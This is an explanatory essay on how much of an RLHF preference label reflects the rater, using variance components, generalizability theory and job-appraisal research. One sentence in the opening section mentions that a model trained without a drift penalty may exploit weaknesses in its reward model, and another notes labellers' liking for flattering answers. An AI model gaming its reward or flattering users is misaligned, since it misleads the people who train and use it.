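# How much of a preference label reflects the rater rather than the response

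## How a preference label is made and how its variance can be split

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. Each recorded judgment is a preference label, and the person who gives it is a rater, or annotator. AI developers rely on these labels because nobody knows how to write a formula for qualities like tone or harmlessness, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

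A rater's choice between answers depends on the rater as well as the answers. One rater likes short replies and another likes thorough ones, and a tired rater may choose differently from a rested one. Psychologists who study job appraisals met this problem long before AI developers did. They split the variance in supervisors' ratings to see how much came from the employee and how much from the supervisor, and found that the supervisor's part was the largest. The same method works on human feedback, with some changes.

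### From two responses to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many AI models. Someone asked if the model knew who South Africa's president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". OpenAI's GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change and suggested checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The label used for training consists of the prompt, the two answers and a mark on the winner.

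A preference label records little information. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes five-point and eight-point scales on which raters show how strongly they prefer one answer, but notes that developers still reduce the result to a plain choice before training on it. The label also means only that the rater preferred one answer to the other, and both may have been wrong.

Raters often produce many labels at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later systems. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all from one person in one sitting. When the team shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were separate observations, the reward model began to memorise them after a single pass,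 so the team kept the pairs from each ranking together.

The model they were fitting is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Fitting the reward model means maximising the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the labels, which makes the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

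In the last step, the AI model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the AI model toward responses with high scores. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the AI model's starting point. Without the penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the AI model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and fits the AI model directly to the labels, using the same formula.

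The formula has no term for who gave the label. Suppose three raters compare the same two responses and split two to one. The best fit gives the winner a two-thirds chance, or a score lead of 0.69. A single rater who judged the pair three times and chose the other response once would produce the same lead. Disagreement between people therefore looks the same in the scores as closeness between responses. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so it makes no difference which of them supplied the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the formula's assumptions and adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

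### Splitting a table of scores

Scores show most clearly what a term for the rater would contain, because a comparison cancels part of the rater's contribution. In an invented example, three raters each score four responses to one prompt from 1 to 10.

| | Ana | Ben | Cam | Response mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 | **8** |
| Response 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | **7** |
| Response 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | **5** |
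| Response 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | **4** |
| Rater mean | **7** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

Each response's mean score estimates the shared component, the part of the judgment that raters in general have in common. Response 1 averages two points above the overall mean of 6, and response 4 averages two points below it. Each rater's mean score shows that rater's severity. Ana averages one point above the overall mean and Cam one point below. They scored the same four responses, so the responses cannot explain the gap between them.

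These averages do not reproduce the whole table. Response 1 has a mean of 8 and Cam runs a point low, so Cam ought to give it a 7. Cam gave it a 6. The same subtraction in every cell leaves this:

| | Ana | Ben | Cam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Response 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Response 3 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Response 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row and column sums to zero, so the remaining values reflect only particular pairings of a rater and a response. Cam likes response 1 less, and response 2 more, than Cam's overall severity would predict, which is why Cam is the only one of the three raters to rank response 2 above response 1.

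Two different things can produce a leftover. It may be rater taste, a stable departure from the consensus: Cam dislikes the chatty style of response 1 and will dislike it next month too. Or it may be occasion noise, variation in one rater's judgments of the same item from one time to another. The full model of a score is then:

rating = overall mean + response + rater severity + rater taste + occasion noise

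Cam's score for response 1 is 6 + 2 − 1 − 1, where the final −1 is taste and occasion noise together.

If the terms are uncorrelated, the total variance is the sum of their variances, which are called variance components. Estimating them requires a small correction because averaging a few scores does not completely remove the leftovers. The leftovers in the table have a variance of 1 (six squared deviations of 1, divided by six degrees of freedom). The response means have a variance of 3.33, but each averages three scores, so we subtract a third of the leftover variance to get 3. The rater means have a variance of 1, and each averages four scores, so we subtract a quarter to get 0.75. Out of a total of 4.75, the responses account for 63%, rater severity for 16%, and taste and occasion noise together for 21%. Twelve scores are too few to give reliable percentages, but the calculation is the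 same for larger datasets.

### What a design can and cannot separate

The calculation worked because every rater scored every response. Statisticians call this a crossed design, and it lets them measure a rater's severity separately from the quality of the responses. If raters score different responses, a rater's low average may reflect harshness or a worse batch of responses. Random assignment helps because, with enough responses per rater, the batches should be similar in quality. Developers who send medical prompts to doctors and coding prompts to programmers lose this benefit because they aren't assigning responses at random.

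To separate taste from occasion noise, a crossed design must also be repeated, meaning that the same rater judges the same response at least twice, preferably after forgetting the first verdict. If Cam keeps scoring response 1 a point lower than the averages predict, the −1 was taste, but if the gap disappears, it was occasion noise. The course notes *Generalizability Theory* call such data, with more than one observation per cell, "uncommon".

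In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve AI models each scored the same 977 Portuguese-language student essays three times. Differences between the essays, including the prompts they answered, accounted for 60% of the variance in scores. Differences in the models' overall severity accounted for 17%. Models also differed in how they scored particular essays, which accounted for 14%, and essays on particular prompts, which accounted for 1%. The remaining 8% was variation between repeats. If each model had scored each essay only once, the 14% and the 8% would have been combined into 22%, with no way to tell how much of it was stable.

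The strictest and most lenient of the twelve models differed in severity by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, the largest rater effect in the study. The models' correlations with the human scores did not reveal this difference. They were all about equal, between 0.47 and 0.56, because being equally harsh on every response doesn't change a rater's correlation.

These percentages do not carry over to people choosing between chatbot answers. The raters were language models, and 38% to 100% of their occasion noise (the variance between repeated ratings), depending on the model, came from the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The shares also depend on which essays are included. Sunkavalli balanced the sample across the range of human scores, and thinks that a plain random sample would probably have changed the essays' share. In any variance split, the raters'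 share tends to be larger when the responses are closer in quality.

Preference datasets rarely come close to this design. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons have a label from only one contractor, because of cost. A single judgment per pair combines the shared component, the rater's taste and the occasion noise. The winning response may be one that most people would prefer, one that this rater tends to like, or one that this rater preferred only on that occasion. Collecting more pairs with one judgment each does not help to separate these possibilities.

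In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (1992) illustrates a milder version of the problem with an invented writing test. When every rater reads every essay, the variance from raters ranking the writers differently is 0.04 and the residual variance is 0.12. In a nested design, where each essay prompt has its own set of raters, these two components are what Brennan calls "completely confounded", and only their sum, 0.16, can be estimated.

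A record of who gave each label would provide some information about differences between raters, since an analyst could compare their choices over many items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, find that the RLHF datasets open to analysis often include timestamps but do not reliably include rater identities. The datasets usually lack data on workload, breaks and time on task, which would help trace occasion noise. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

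### Two older vocabularies for the same split

In educational measurement, this way of splitting variance is called generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the first comprehensive treatment of it in 1972. Before them, test theorists wrote a score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory divides that error by source, and a source such as raters or essay prompts is called a facet. It replaces the true score with the universe score, the average a person would get over every rater and prompt the investigator is willing to accept.

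Brennan imagines one researcher who is willing to accept only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, and another who wants high-school teachers. Each researcher has a different universe, and the same essay may have a different universe score in each. The response term in the model above is likewise an average over some population of raters, so it can change when experts replace crowdworkers.

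A more popular vocabulary comes from the 2021 book *Noise* by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein describe two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. One judge is tougher on average, and that difference is level noise. Either judge may decide the same case differently on a bad day, which is occasion noise. The two would also rank the ten cases differently, because a tough judge can be lenient toward certain defendants. This is pattern noise, which is often the largest of the three. Sibony and Sunstein attribute it to the judges' own values, preferences and tastes.

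The definition of pattern noise varies somewhat. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, so total noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared. Rater taste corresponds to the part of pattern noise that persists from one occasion to the next.

| Term in the model | Generalizability theory | *Noise* |
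|---|---|---|
| Response | Universe score | Not noise |
| Rater severity | Main effect of the rater | Level noise |
| Rater taste | Interaction of rater and response | Stable part of pattern noise |
| Occasion noise | Residual, which also absorbs taste if nobody repeats a judgment | Occasion noise |

Both vocabularies allow for the possibility that raters' bad days are correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who work under the same strain, for instance after long stretches of distressing material, could all shift in the same direction. Their paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference ranking. If they are right, some of the apparent consensus about the responses comes from shared working conditions.

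### "Due to the rater" does not yet mean "wrong"

Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, that noise is "unwanted variability", so variability counts as noise only when it is unwanted. Nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. But if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, at least one of them must be wrong.

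Preference labels contain both kinds of disagreement, sometimes within a single pair. In the PRISM example, a rater who chose "Jacob Zuma" because they thought the name was correct would have made a mistake. But sensible people can disagree, even after a long conversation, about whether GPT-4's added advice to check the latest sources is helpful or tiresome. Either disagreement counts as rater taste if it is stable.

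The variance split cannot separate mistakes from legitimate differences, because the calculation does not use a correct answer. Kahneman considers this convenient, since an organisation can measure how much its staff disagree without first establishing who is right. But it also limits what anyone can conclude from the split. Cam may have marked response 1 down because only Cam noticed that it cites a book that does not exist. In that case, the −1 in the table reflects an error the other raters missed, and the consensus is wrong.

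When raters share a bias, the variance it causes is attributed to the response, not to the rater, because the raters agree with one another. Lambert lists several known biases of preference data, including a liking for long answers and for answers that flatter the user.

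## What studies of job appraisals found when they separated rater from ratee

Many companies ask several people, typically bosses, peers and subordinates, to rate the same manager, and collect a self-rating as well. This is called 360-degree or multisource feedback, and it is usually meant to help managers improve. Unlike an ordinary annual appraisal, it also gives psychologists several people's scores for one person, the ratee, on the same scales.

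Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two such datasets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Each manager received scores on three dimensions of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. Idiosyncratic rater effects are whatever all of one rater's scores share with each other but not with anyone else's. These effects accounted for 62% of the variance in one dataset and 53% in the other. The managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%.

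### Where the percentages come from

With seven raters and three dimensions, each manager has 21 scores. The variance split depends on how strongly these scores correlate across managers. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) reports the correlations for 22,420 managers whose raters filled in the same leadership questionnaire. Three averages of these correlations are enough to estimate the split roughly.

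| Pair of scores | Average correlation | What the two scores share |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, different dimensions | 0.15 | General performance |
| Different raters, same dimension | 0.21 | General performance and performance on that dimension |
| Same rater, different dimensions | 0.81 | General performance and the rater's overall impression |

Suppose every score has a variance of 1 and is the sum of uncorrelated parts. The correlation between two scores then equals the variance of the parts they share. When two raters score a manager on different dimensions, their scores share only the manager's general performance and correlate at 0.15, so general performance has a variance of 0.15. When they score the same dimension, the correlation rises to 0.21, so performance on that dimension adds 0.06. One rater's scores on two dimensions correlate at 0.81. General performance accounts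 for 0.15 of that, and the rater accounts for the other 0.66. The remaining variance, 1 − 0.15 − 0.06 − 0.66 = 0.13, comes from random error and any view a rater holds about only one dimension.

Hoffman and colleagues also report average correlations of 0.18, 0.28 and 0.75 for 2,350 managers whom Mount and colleagues studied in 1998 with a different questionnaire. The same subtractions give 0.18 for general performance, 0.10 for dimensions, 0.57 for the rater and 0.15 for the remainder.

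The correlation of 0.81 is an example of what psychologists call halo, where one overall impression influences the scores on every dimension. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike complained that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". Some managers really are good at everything, but other raters should notice that too, and their agreement would then count as general performance. The 0.66 is the part of the impression that other raters don't share. Adding a second rater therefore provides much more information than asking one rater about more dimensions, because that rater's new scores will mostly repeat the old ones.

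The published studies go beyond these three averages by using confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, researchers propose a set of factors, which are unobserved variables, and check how well these factors reproduce all 210 correlations between the 21 scores. They can then test whether some pairs of raters agree more than others.

### Do raters of the same rank share a view?

Some pairs of raters of the same rank clearly agree more than pairs of different ranks. In the larger dataset, two bosses' scores for a manager's technical performance correlated at 0.36, while a boss's and a subordinate's correlated at only 0.13 to 0.20. Appraisal researchers call a departure shared by raters of the same rank a source effect. The equivalent in preference data is a pool effect, which is shared by a group such as crowdworkers or experts.

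Mount and colleagues concluded in 1998 that the apparent effects of a rater's rank were really the effects of individual raters. Earlier studies had often used one boss and one peer per manager, or averaged the raters within each rank, so they couldn't separate one boss's view from the view of bosses in general. Mount's team had two raters of each rank and compared a model with a separate factor for each of the seven raters to a model with one factor for each rank. The individual model fitted far better. When Hoffman and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same data, the individual model scored 0.996 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, and the rank model scored 0.633. Mount's team attributed a little over 70% of the variance to individual raters.

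Hoffman and colleagues objected that this was an unfair test. The source model required two bosses to have exactly the same overall impression of a manager, which nobody would expect. The individual model let the raters' factors correlate, so these factors could include views that the bosses shared. The correlations averaged 0.33 between raters of the same rank and 0.19 between raters of different ranks, which showed some sharing.

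Hoffman's team therefore used two layers of factors. The first layer has a factor for each rater's overall impression of the manager. The second has a factor for each rank, which partly explains the impressions of the two raters of that rank. The rest of each rater's impression is treated as idiosyncratic. This model fitted Mount's data about as well as the individual model (0.995), with nine fewer quantities to estimate.

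Among bosses, peers and subordinates in the larger dataset, a rater's overall impression accounted for about 79% of the variance in a score. The average correlation between these impressions and the factor shared by raters of the same rank was 0.49. Squaring that gives 0.24, so about a quarter of the variance in impressions was common to raters of the same rank. This shared part, the source effect, was about 19% of the variance in a score. The other 60% was specific to the individual rater.

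Under the new model, individual raters accounted for 49% of the variance in Mount's data and source accounted for 25%. The total of 74% is close to what Mount's team had attributed to individual raters alone.

The averages over each team's two datasets look like this:

| | Individual rater | Source | General performance | Dimensions | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scullen and colleagues | 58% | 8% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
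| Hoffman and colleagues | 55% | 22% | 3.5% | 7% | 14.5% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100%. In the second row, this is partly because self-ratings have no source component and so are left out of that column.

The two teams' estimates of the individual rater's effect are close, but Hoffman's source effects are nearly three times as large as Scullen's. Hoffman's team attributes the difference to Scullen's statistical method, the correlated-uniqueness model, which has no factor for the rater. It splits each score into the manager's performance and a leftover, called the uniqueness. Leftovers can correlate when the scores come from the same rater or from raters of the same rank, but not when one comes from a boss and the other from a peer. If bosses and peers in fact form similar impressions, the model counts their agreement as performance, which makes the performance estimates too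 high and the source estimates too low.

Bosses and peers seem to form similar impressions. In Hoffman's analysis, the factors for bosses and peers correlated at 0.86 on average, compared with 0.69 for peers and subordinates and 0.55 for bosses and subordinates. Groups one level apart in the hierarchy agreed more than groups two levels apart.

But these high correlations also make the disagreement smaller than the table suggests. They average 0.70, so something common to all ranks could account for about 70% of the source variance. Calling that common part "general performance" would move about 15 of the 22 percentage points into the general column, bringing general performance to about 19% and source effects to about 7%, close to Scullen's 8%. Hoffman and colleagues put the total that raters share, whether through source, general performance or dimensions, at 32% in their own study and 31%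 in Scullen's. The dispute is mostly about what to call the agreement between raters, and the individual rater's share is more than half either way.

### What the rater's part contains

These studies could not separate the possible causes of the "idiosyncratic rater effect". Suppose Dana rates a manager much lower than the other raters do on all three dimensions. Dana may be a severe rater who marks everyone low. Dana may dislike the manager, or remember one failed project, and let that affect every score, which is called halo. Or Dana may be the only rater who works with the manager on a client account that is going badly, and may be reporting what happened. A bad mood could also lower all three scores, because raters usually give them in one sitting. Each explanation produces three low scores that agree with each other but not with the other raters' scores.

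Dana's scores for other managers would show whether Dana is severe in general. But most appraisal data have the nested design from the previous section, in which each manager is rated by their own bosses, peers and subordinates, and few raters score more than one manager. A rater's general severity and their particular view of one manager therefore end up in the same factor.

Real companies often have some overlap. One supervisor may rate managers A and B, while A's second supervisor rates only A and B's second supervisor rates only B. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, took advantage of this at a British manufacturing company where 244 supervisors had rated 392 managers. They used a Bayesian model, which can estimate many variance components from such a patchy table without discarding data. For one supervisor's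 score on one dimension, the variance split as follows:

| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| The manager's general performance | 28.8% |
| The supervisor's severity | 21.9% |
| The supervisor's particular view of this manager | 34.1% |
| The supervisor's view of this manager on this dimension | 6.9% |
| Everything else, including residual error | 8.3% |

Rater-related variance came to almost 70%, including a few small terms in the last row that also involve the supervisor. When Jackson and colleagues averaged over about two supervisors and all the dimensions, rater-related variance was still 49.9%, about the same as the 49.7% for general performance.

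Their second sample came from a rating service that British banks, retailers and other companies used. In it, 397 supervisors rated 342 managers, with too little overlap to separate a supervisor's overall severity from their view of a particular manager. These two effects together accounted for 46.5% of the variance in a dimension score, and general performance accounted for 27.6%. Across both samples and every level of averaging, rater-related effects accounted for at least 49% of the variance, and general performance for at least 27%.

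These supervisors had training that included practice assessments, and those in the second sample had to pass an evaluation before rating anyone. Hoffman and colleagues say that decades of attempts to improve rating forms and train raters have reduced idiosyncratic effects modestly or not at all.

Severity cancels when one rater compares two responses, so for preference labels it matters how much of the rater's part is severity. In the manufacturing company, severity made up about two-fifths of the sum of severity and the particular view of a manager. A 2015 study by O'Neill and colleagues, which Jackson's team cites, put severity at 23% of the variance and the particular view at 25%, so severity was nearly half of the sum. In both studies, the particular view was the larger component, and it doesn't cancel.

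This component may include more than rater taste, such as what only that supervisor has seen of the manager. It may also include occasion noise, since Jackson and colleagues had no repeated ratings of the same managers.

*The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, analyzed the same two samples with all ranks of rater together and got very different results. Source effects accounted for 31% to 58% of the variance and general performance for 27% to 39%. Individual raters accounted for only 6% to 17% of the variance in dimension scores. The team's explanation is that raters look more important when an analysis leaves out source effects.

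That explanation seems incomplete, because dropping ratings by peers and subordinates shouldn't change how much two supervisors disagree about the same manager. Scaling may be part of the reason. The team standardised the ratings to a variance of about 1 and multiplied the rater terms by a correction for the overlap between raters and ratees. The published components for the manufacturing company add up to only 0.37 in the analysis of all ranks, compared with 0.98 in the analysis of supervisors alone. If the correction shrank the rater terms in the analysis of all ranks, the figure of 6% to 17% understates how much a single rating depends on who gave it. The supervisor analysis also fits better with the modest correlations between raters that Hoffman and colleagues report.

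### Is the rater's part a bias or a partial view?

Personnel researchers care about this question because they correct their results for errors in the ratings. Suppose they want to know how well a test of cognitive ability predicts job performance, but all they have is supervisors' ratings. Errors in the ratings weaken the correlation, so researchers divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the share of variance they consider trustworthy:

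corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies and estimated the reliability of supervisors' overall ratings from the agreement between supervisors. Its estimate of 0.52 became the usual value for correcting correlations for unreliability in ratings. With that value, an observed correlation of 0.29 between cognitive ability and ratings becomes 0.40. Hoffman and colleagues prefer a reliability of 0.855, which counts all explained variance as reliable, including the part specific to one rater. With their value, the corrected correlation is 0.31.

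The case for 0.52 is that two supervisors are supposed to be measuring the same thing. If only one of them reports something, no other rating confirms it, and it may come from leniency, halo, mood or carelessness. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) called the part of an overall impression unique to one rater "halo error". Scullen and colleagues also took this part to be mostly bias and called for research on how to reduce it.

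Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, rejected this approach. They argued that raters differ systematically, so researchers should not treat the variance between them as random measurement error. Supervisors may differ in their positions, their relationships with the employee and their political motives. One may know the employee from meetings with clients and another from managing deliveries, and the employee may really be better at one than the other. Murphy and DeShon recommended generalizability theory instead, because it lets researchers decide which sources of variance count as error for a given purpose. They also showed that the correlation between raters can underestimate reliability or overestimate it, for example when the raters share a prejudice that inflates their agreement.

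Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, objected that under this reasoning researchers could no longer apply standard measurement models to job ratings or to other measures in the field. They defended the older approach of treating two raters like two parallel versions of a test. In their view, Murphy and DeShon had confused the question of whether a measure is consistent with the question of what it measures. Murphy and DeShon answered in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that the field had moved beyond this strict separation, and that a measurement model should reflect how people produce the scores.

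Part of this argument is about what the ratings are for. A company that bases a promotion on one supervisor's score may want to know whether another supervisor would have given the same score. Disagreement between raters is enough to answer that question, and anything in the score that is particular to one supervisor counts as error, even if it is true. A researcher who wants to know whether the supervisor described the employee correctly cannot assume that those particulars are error, and needs some evidence from outside the ratings.

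Lance, Hoffman and colleagues (2008) reviewed evidence of that kind in *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space*. They contrast a "normative accuracy" view, in which a rating is the sum of a true score, systematic rater bias and random error, with an "ecological" view, in which people notice what matters for their own dealings with the ratee. In their example, a graduate student teaches one class, studies in another and has fellow students as colleagues. The three groups see different behaviour, so their ratings could differ without any being wrong.

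If a rater's departure from the true score is only bias, it should not correlate with independent measures related to the ratee's performance. Lance and colleagues describe a 1992 study of 261 US Air Force mechanics, who were rated by themselves, their supervisors and their peers. The researchers extracted a factor for each source and correlated it with the mechanics' aptitude, technical school grades, job knowledge and experience. Eight of the 16 correlations were statistically significant and in the expected direction. Results were similar in a later study of 1,017 people in six other Air Force jobs.

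Hoffman and Woehr (2009), in *Disentangling the Meaning of Multisource Performance Rating Source and Dimension Factors*, ran a more specific test with people in an executive MBA programme. If different groups of raters see different sides of a person, their source factors should correlate with different outside measures, and they did. According to Lance and colleagues, the subordinates' factor correlated most strongly with measures of leadership skill, and the peers' factor with measures of interpersonal skill. A general tendency to be generous or harsh would not easily produce this pattern.

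Lance and colleagues also cite more direct evidence about halo. In a 1990 study by Nathan and Tippins, selection tests predicted ratings better when the ratings showed more halo, which would be surprising if halo were only error. In a 1991 experiment, raters' overall scores correlated at 0.57 with the part of their general impression that came from the ratee's performance, and at 0.19 with the part that did not.

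All this is good evidence that source effects are more than bias, but most of it concerns what bosses or peers have in common. It doesn't show that disagreement between one boss and another is equally informative, even though that disagreement accounts for the larger share of the variance. Hoffman and colleagues offer a possible reason why individual raters might honestly disagree, which is that managers treat some colleagues better than others, so two subordinates may have had different experiences of the same manager. But they say researchers still need to find out how much of the idiosyncratic part is bias.

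Jackson and colleagues tried a rough compromise in their supervisor study. They borrowed a figure from research on assessment centres, where trained observers score candidates on several simulated work tasks. In that research, 34% to 38% of the variance in scores reflected real differences in how a candidate did from task to task. Jackson's team assumed that the same proportion of the supervisors' systematic rater variance was valid information about performance in different settings. This raised reliability from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 in one sample, and from 0.49 to 0.66 in the other. The result depends heavily on the assumption, and the evidence for it is weak, because assessment centres choose tasks that differ from each other and nobody knows whether two supervisors' experiences of one manager differ as much. Jackson and colleagues call the result a theoretical estimate and suggest an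 experiment in which every rater observes the same people in every work setting, so that the effects of rater and setting can be separated.

Jackson and colleagues cite work by Burke and colleagues (2014) on fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters often watch the same person at the same time. Burke's team gives a provisional reliability of about 0.80, well above 0.52. The comparison is loose because the jobs and rating methods also differ, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in ordinary appraisals comes from raters seeing different behaviour.

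This source of disagreement should be smaller in preference labelling, because all the raters of a pair read the same two responses. They may still know different things about the subject, but no rater has seen more of a response than the others, whereas a supervisor may have worked with an employee for a year. The strongest reason for treating a supervisor's private view as valid therefore applies less to a preference label, and the figure of more than half from job appraisals may be too high for raters of AI responses.

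## What changes when the rater compares two responses instead of scoring one

A rater who marks everything low can produce the same preference labels as a generous one. Partly for this reason, British exam researchers use comparisons to check whether examining boards apply the same standard. They show judges pairs of students' scripts from different boards and ask which is better. In *Paired Comparison Methods*, Bramley (2007) describes the judges' severity as "experimentally removed", because only the relative merit of the scripts matters.

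### What cancels

The rating model from the first section shows how this works. Suppose one rater scores responses A and B to the same prompt:

score of A = overall mean + response A + severity + taste for A + noise on A

score of B = overall mean + response B + severity + taste for B + noise on B

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

A − B = (response A − response B) + (taste for A − taste for B) + (noise on A − noise on B)

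The overall mean and the rater's severity are the same in both lines, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. In the invented table, Cam gave response 1 a 6 and response 2 a 7, a difference of −1. Cam's habit of scoring a point low lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect that difference. The shared component is one point higher for response 1, but Cam's taste and occasion noise together are two points higher for response 2.

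A rater's bad mood or dislike of the prompt's topic also cancels out if it lowers both scores equally. Comparisons avoid some problems with rating scales too, because the rater only has to pick one of two items. Gaudreau, Persaud and Tanrikulu point out in *Rating or comparing?* (2026) that people who rate many items may shift their internal standard as they go, or use only a few of the numbers.

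In the invented table, the variance components were 3 for the responses, 0.75 for severity, and 1 for taste and occasion noise combined. Comparing two random responses removes the severity component and doubles the other two, because the difference between two scores includes the response variance and the noise from both. The responses then account for 6 out of 8, or 75% of the variance, up from 63%.

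The same arithmetic lowers the rater's share in job appraisals. Suppose individual raters account for 55% of the variance, the average in Hoffman's two datasets, and severity makes up two-fifths of that, as in the British manufacturing company. Removing severity takes 22 points from both the rater's part and the total, leaving 33 out of 78, or 42%. In the manufacturing company, the rater-related share would fall from almost 70% to about 60%. The finding that raters account for more than half of a score therefore can't be applied directly to preference labels. Their share of a comparison could be above or below half, even before accounting for the fact that all raters of a pair read the same text.

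Subtraction can also remove some of the shared component. Two responses from the same AI model may both be excellent or both be poor, and the quality they have in common cancels. Suppose the pairs in the invented example are close in quality, so the shared difference has a variance of 3 instead of 6. Taste and occasion noise still contribute 2, so the shared component falls to 60% of the total variance, slightly below its share in the original scores.

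### Rater habits that survive

A rater's bias toward the response on the left, or the one shown first, doesn't cancel out when they compare two responses, because it favours only one of them. Developers can randomise the order so that no response gains an advantage overall, but the bias still adds error to individual labels.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested whether raters favour a response because of its position. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a dataset released by Anthropic. The students preferred the first response in 43% of judgments and the second in 37%, and had no preference in the other 20%. But the first responses also received higher scores when the students rated each response separately, so the gap probably reflects quality. If some students favoured the first position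 and others the second, their habits could cancel out in these totals.

Raters also vary in how large a difference they need to see before they choose one response over the other. One rater may call a tie where another sees a slight advantage. Removing the tie option forces both to choose, but the first rater may then be guessing.

The most important rater effect that remains in a comparison is the weight each rater gives to qualities such as length, tone and caution. Suppose Ana values length more than other raters do, by half a point for every 100 words. If both responses have 300 words, this adds 1.5 points to each and cancels. If response A has 500 words and response B has 300, it gives A an extra lead of one point. Similarly, a rater's dislike of safety warnings affects the comparison only when one response has more of them than the other. Rater taste can therefore affect the label more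 when two responses differ a lot in style than when they differ only in whether a fact is right.

### Comparing is not quite subtracting

The subtraction assumes that raters reach the same verdict whether they compare two responses directly or score each one separately and take the difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev could test this because the same students did both tasks, at different times. Two students judged each pair, and their agreement was measured with kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.38 when their separate scores were converted into preferences and 0.40 when they compared the responses directly. The subtraction model predicts similar figures because severity cancels in both.

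The researchers also measured how well the students agreed on the scores themselves and on how strongly they preferred one response. Agreement was slightly higher for the separate scores, with a kappa of 0.48 against 0.43, even though severity affects only those scores. A likely reason is that the scores also reflect differences in quality between responses to different prompts. Students can agree on those differences, but comparing two responses to the same prompt removes them.

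Students' preferences when scoring responses matched their own preferences when comparing them for only 60% of pairs, or 88% if a tie in either task counts as a match. The pairs that caused the strongest disagreement overlapped by only about 25% between the tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scoring and comparing may measure different things. However, no student did the same task twice, so ordinary inconsistency could explain part of the mismatch.

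In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judging the aesthetics of images agreed more when they compared images directly (kappa of 0.373) than when comparisons were derived from their ratings (0.306). Differences in the experts' severity can't explain the gap, because both figures measure agreement on comparisons. The rating scale may explain it, since it had only five levels and an expert's standard could drift from one image to the next.

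Showing two responses together can change their scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings of AI responses shown in pairs with ratings of the same responses shown one at a time. The implied rankings were inconsistent for 58% of 500 comparisons. Ties may account for some of that, because separate scores on a seven-point scale are often equal. The paper attributes the inconsistency to raters paying attention to different qualities when they see two responses together. If so, seeing one response changes how a rater judges the other, and a preference label doesn't reflect exactly the same tastes as a score.

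### From agreement to variance

Preference datasets rarely contain the scores needed to calculate variance components, but some contain two raters' choices for the same pairs. With a few assumptions, the rate at which the two raters agree is enough to estimate how much of a label's variance is shared between raters.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed this approach in the 1920s. He assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression on a judge each time, and that the judge picks whichever of two objects makes the stronger impression. The difference between the impressions is called the latent difference because nobody observes it directly. Bramley explains that Thurstone's law first applied to one judge repeating the same comparison, and that extending it to a group of judges required a "much bigger assumption". The Bradley-Terry formula makes the same extension, so it treats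 disagreement between people like one person's inconsistency. It also replaces Thurstone's normal distribution with the very similar logistic one.

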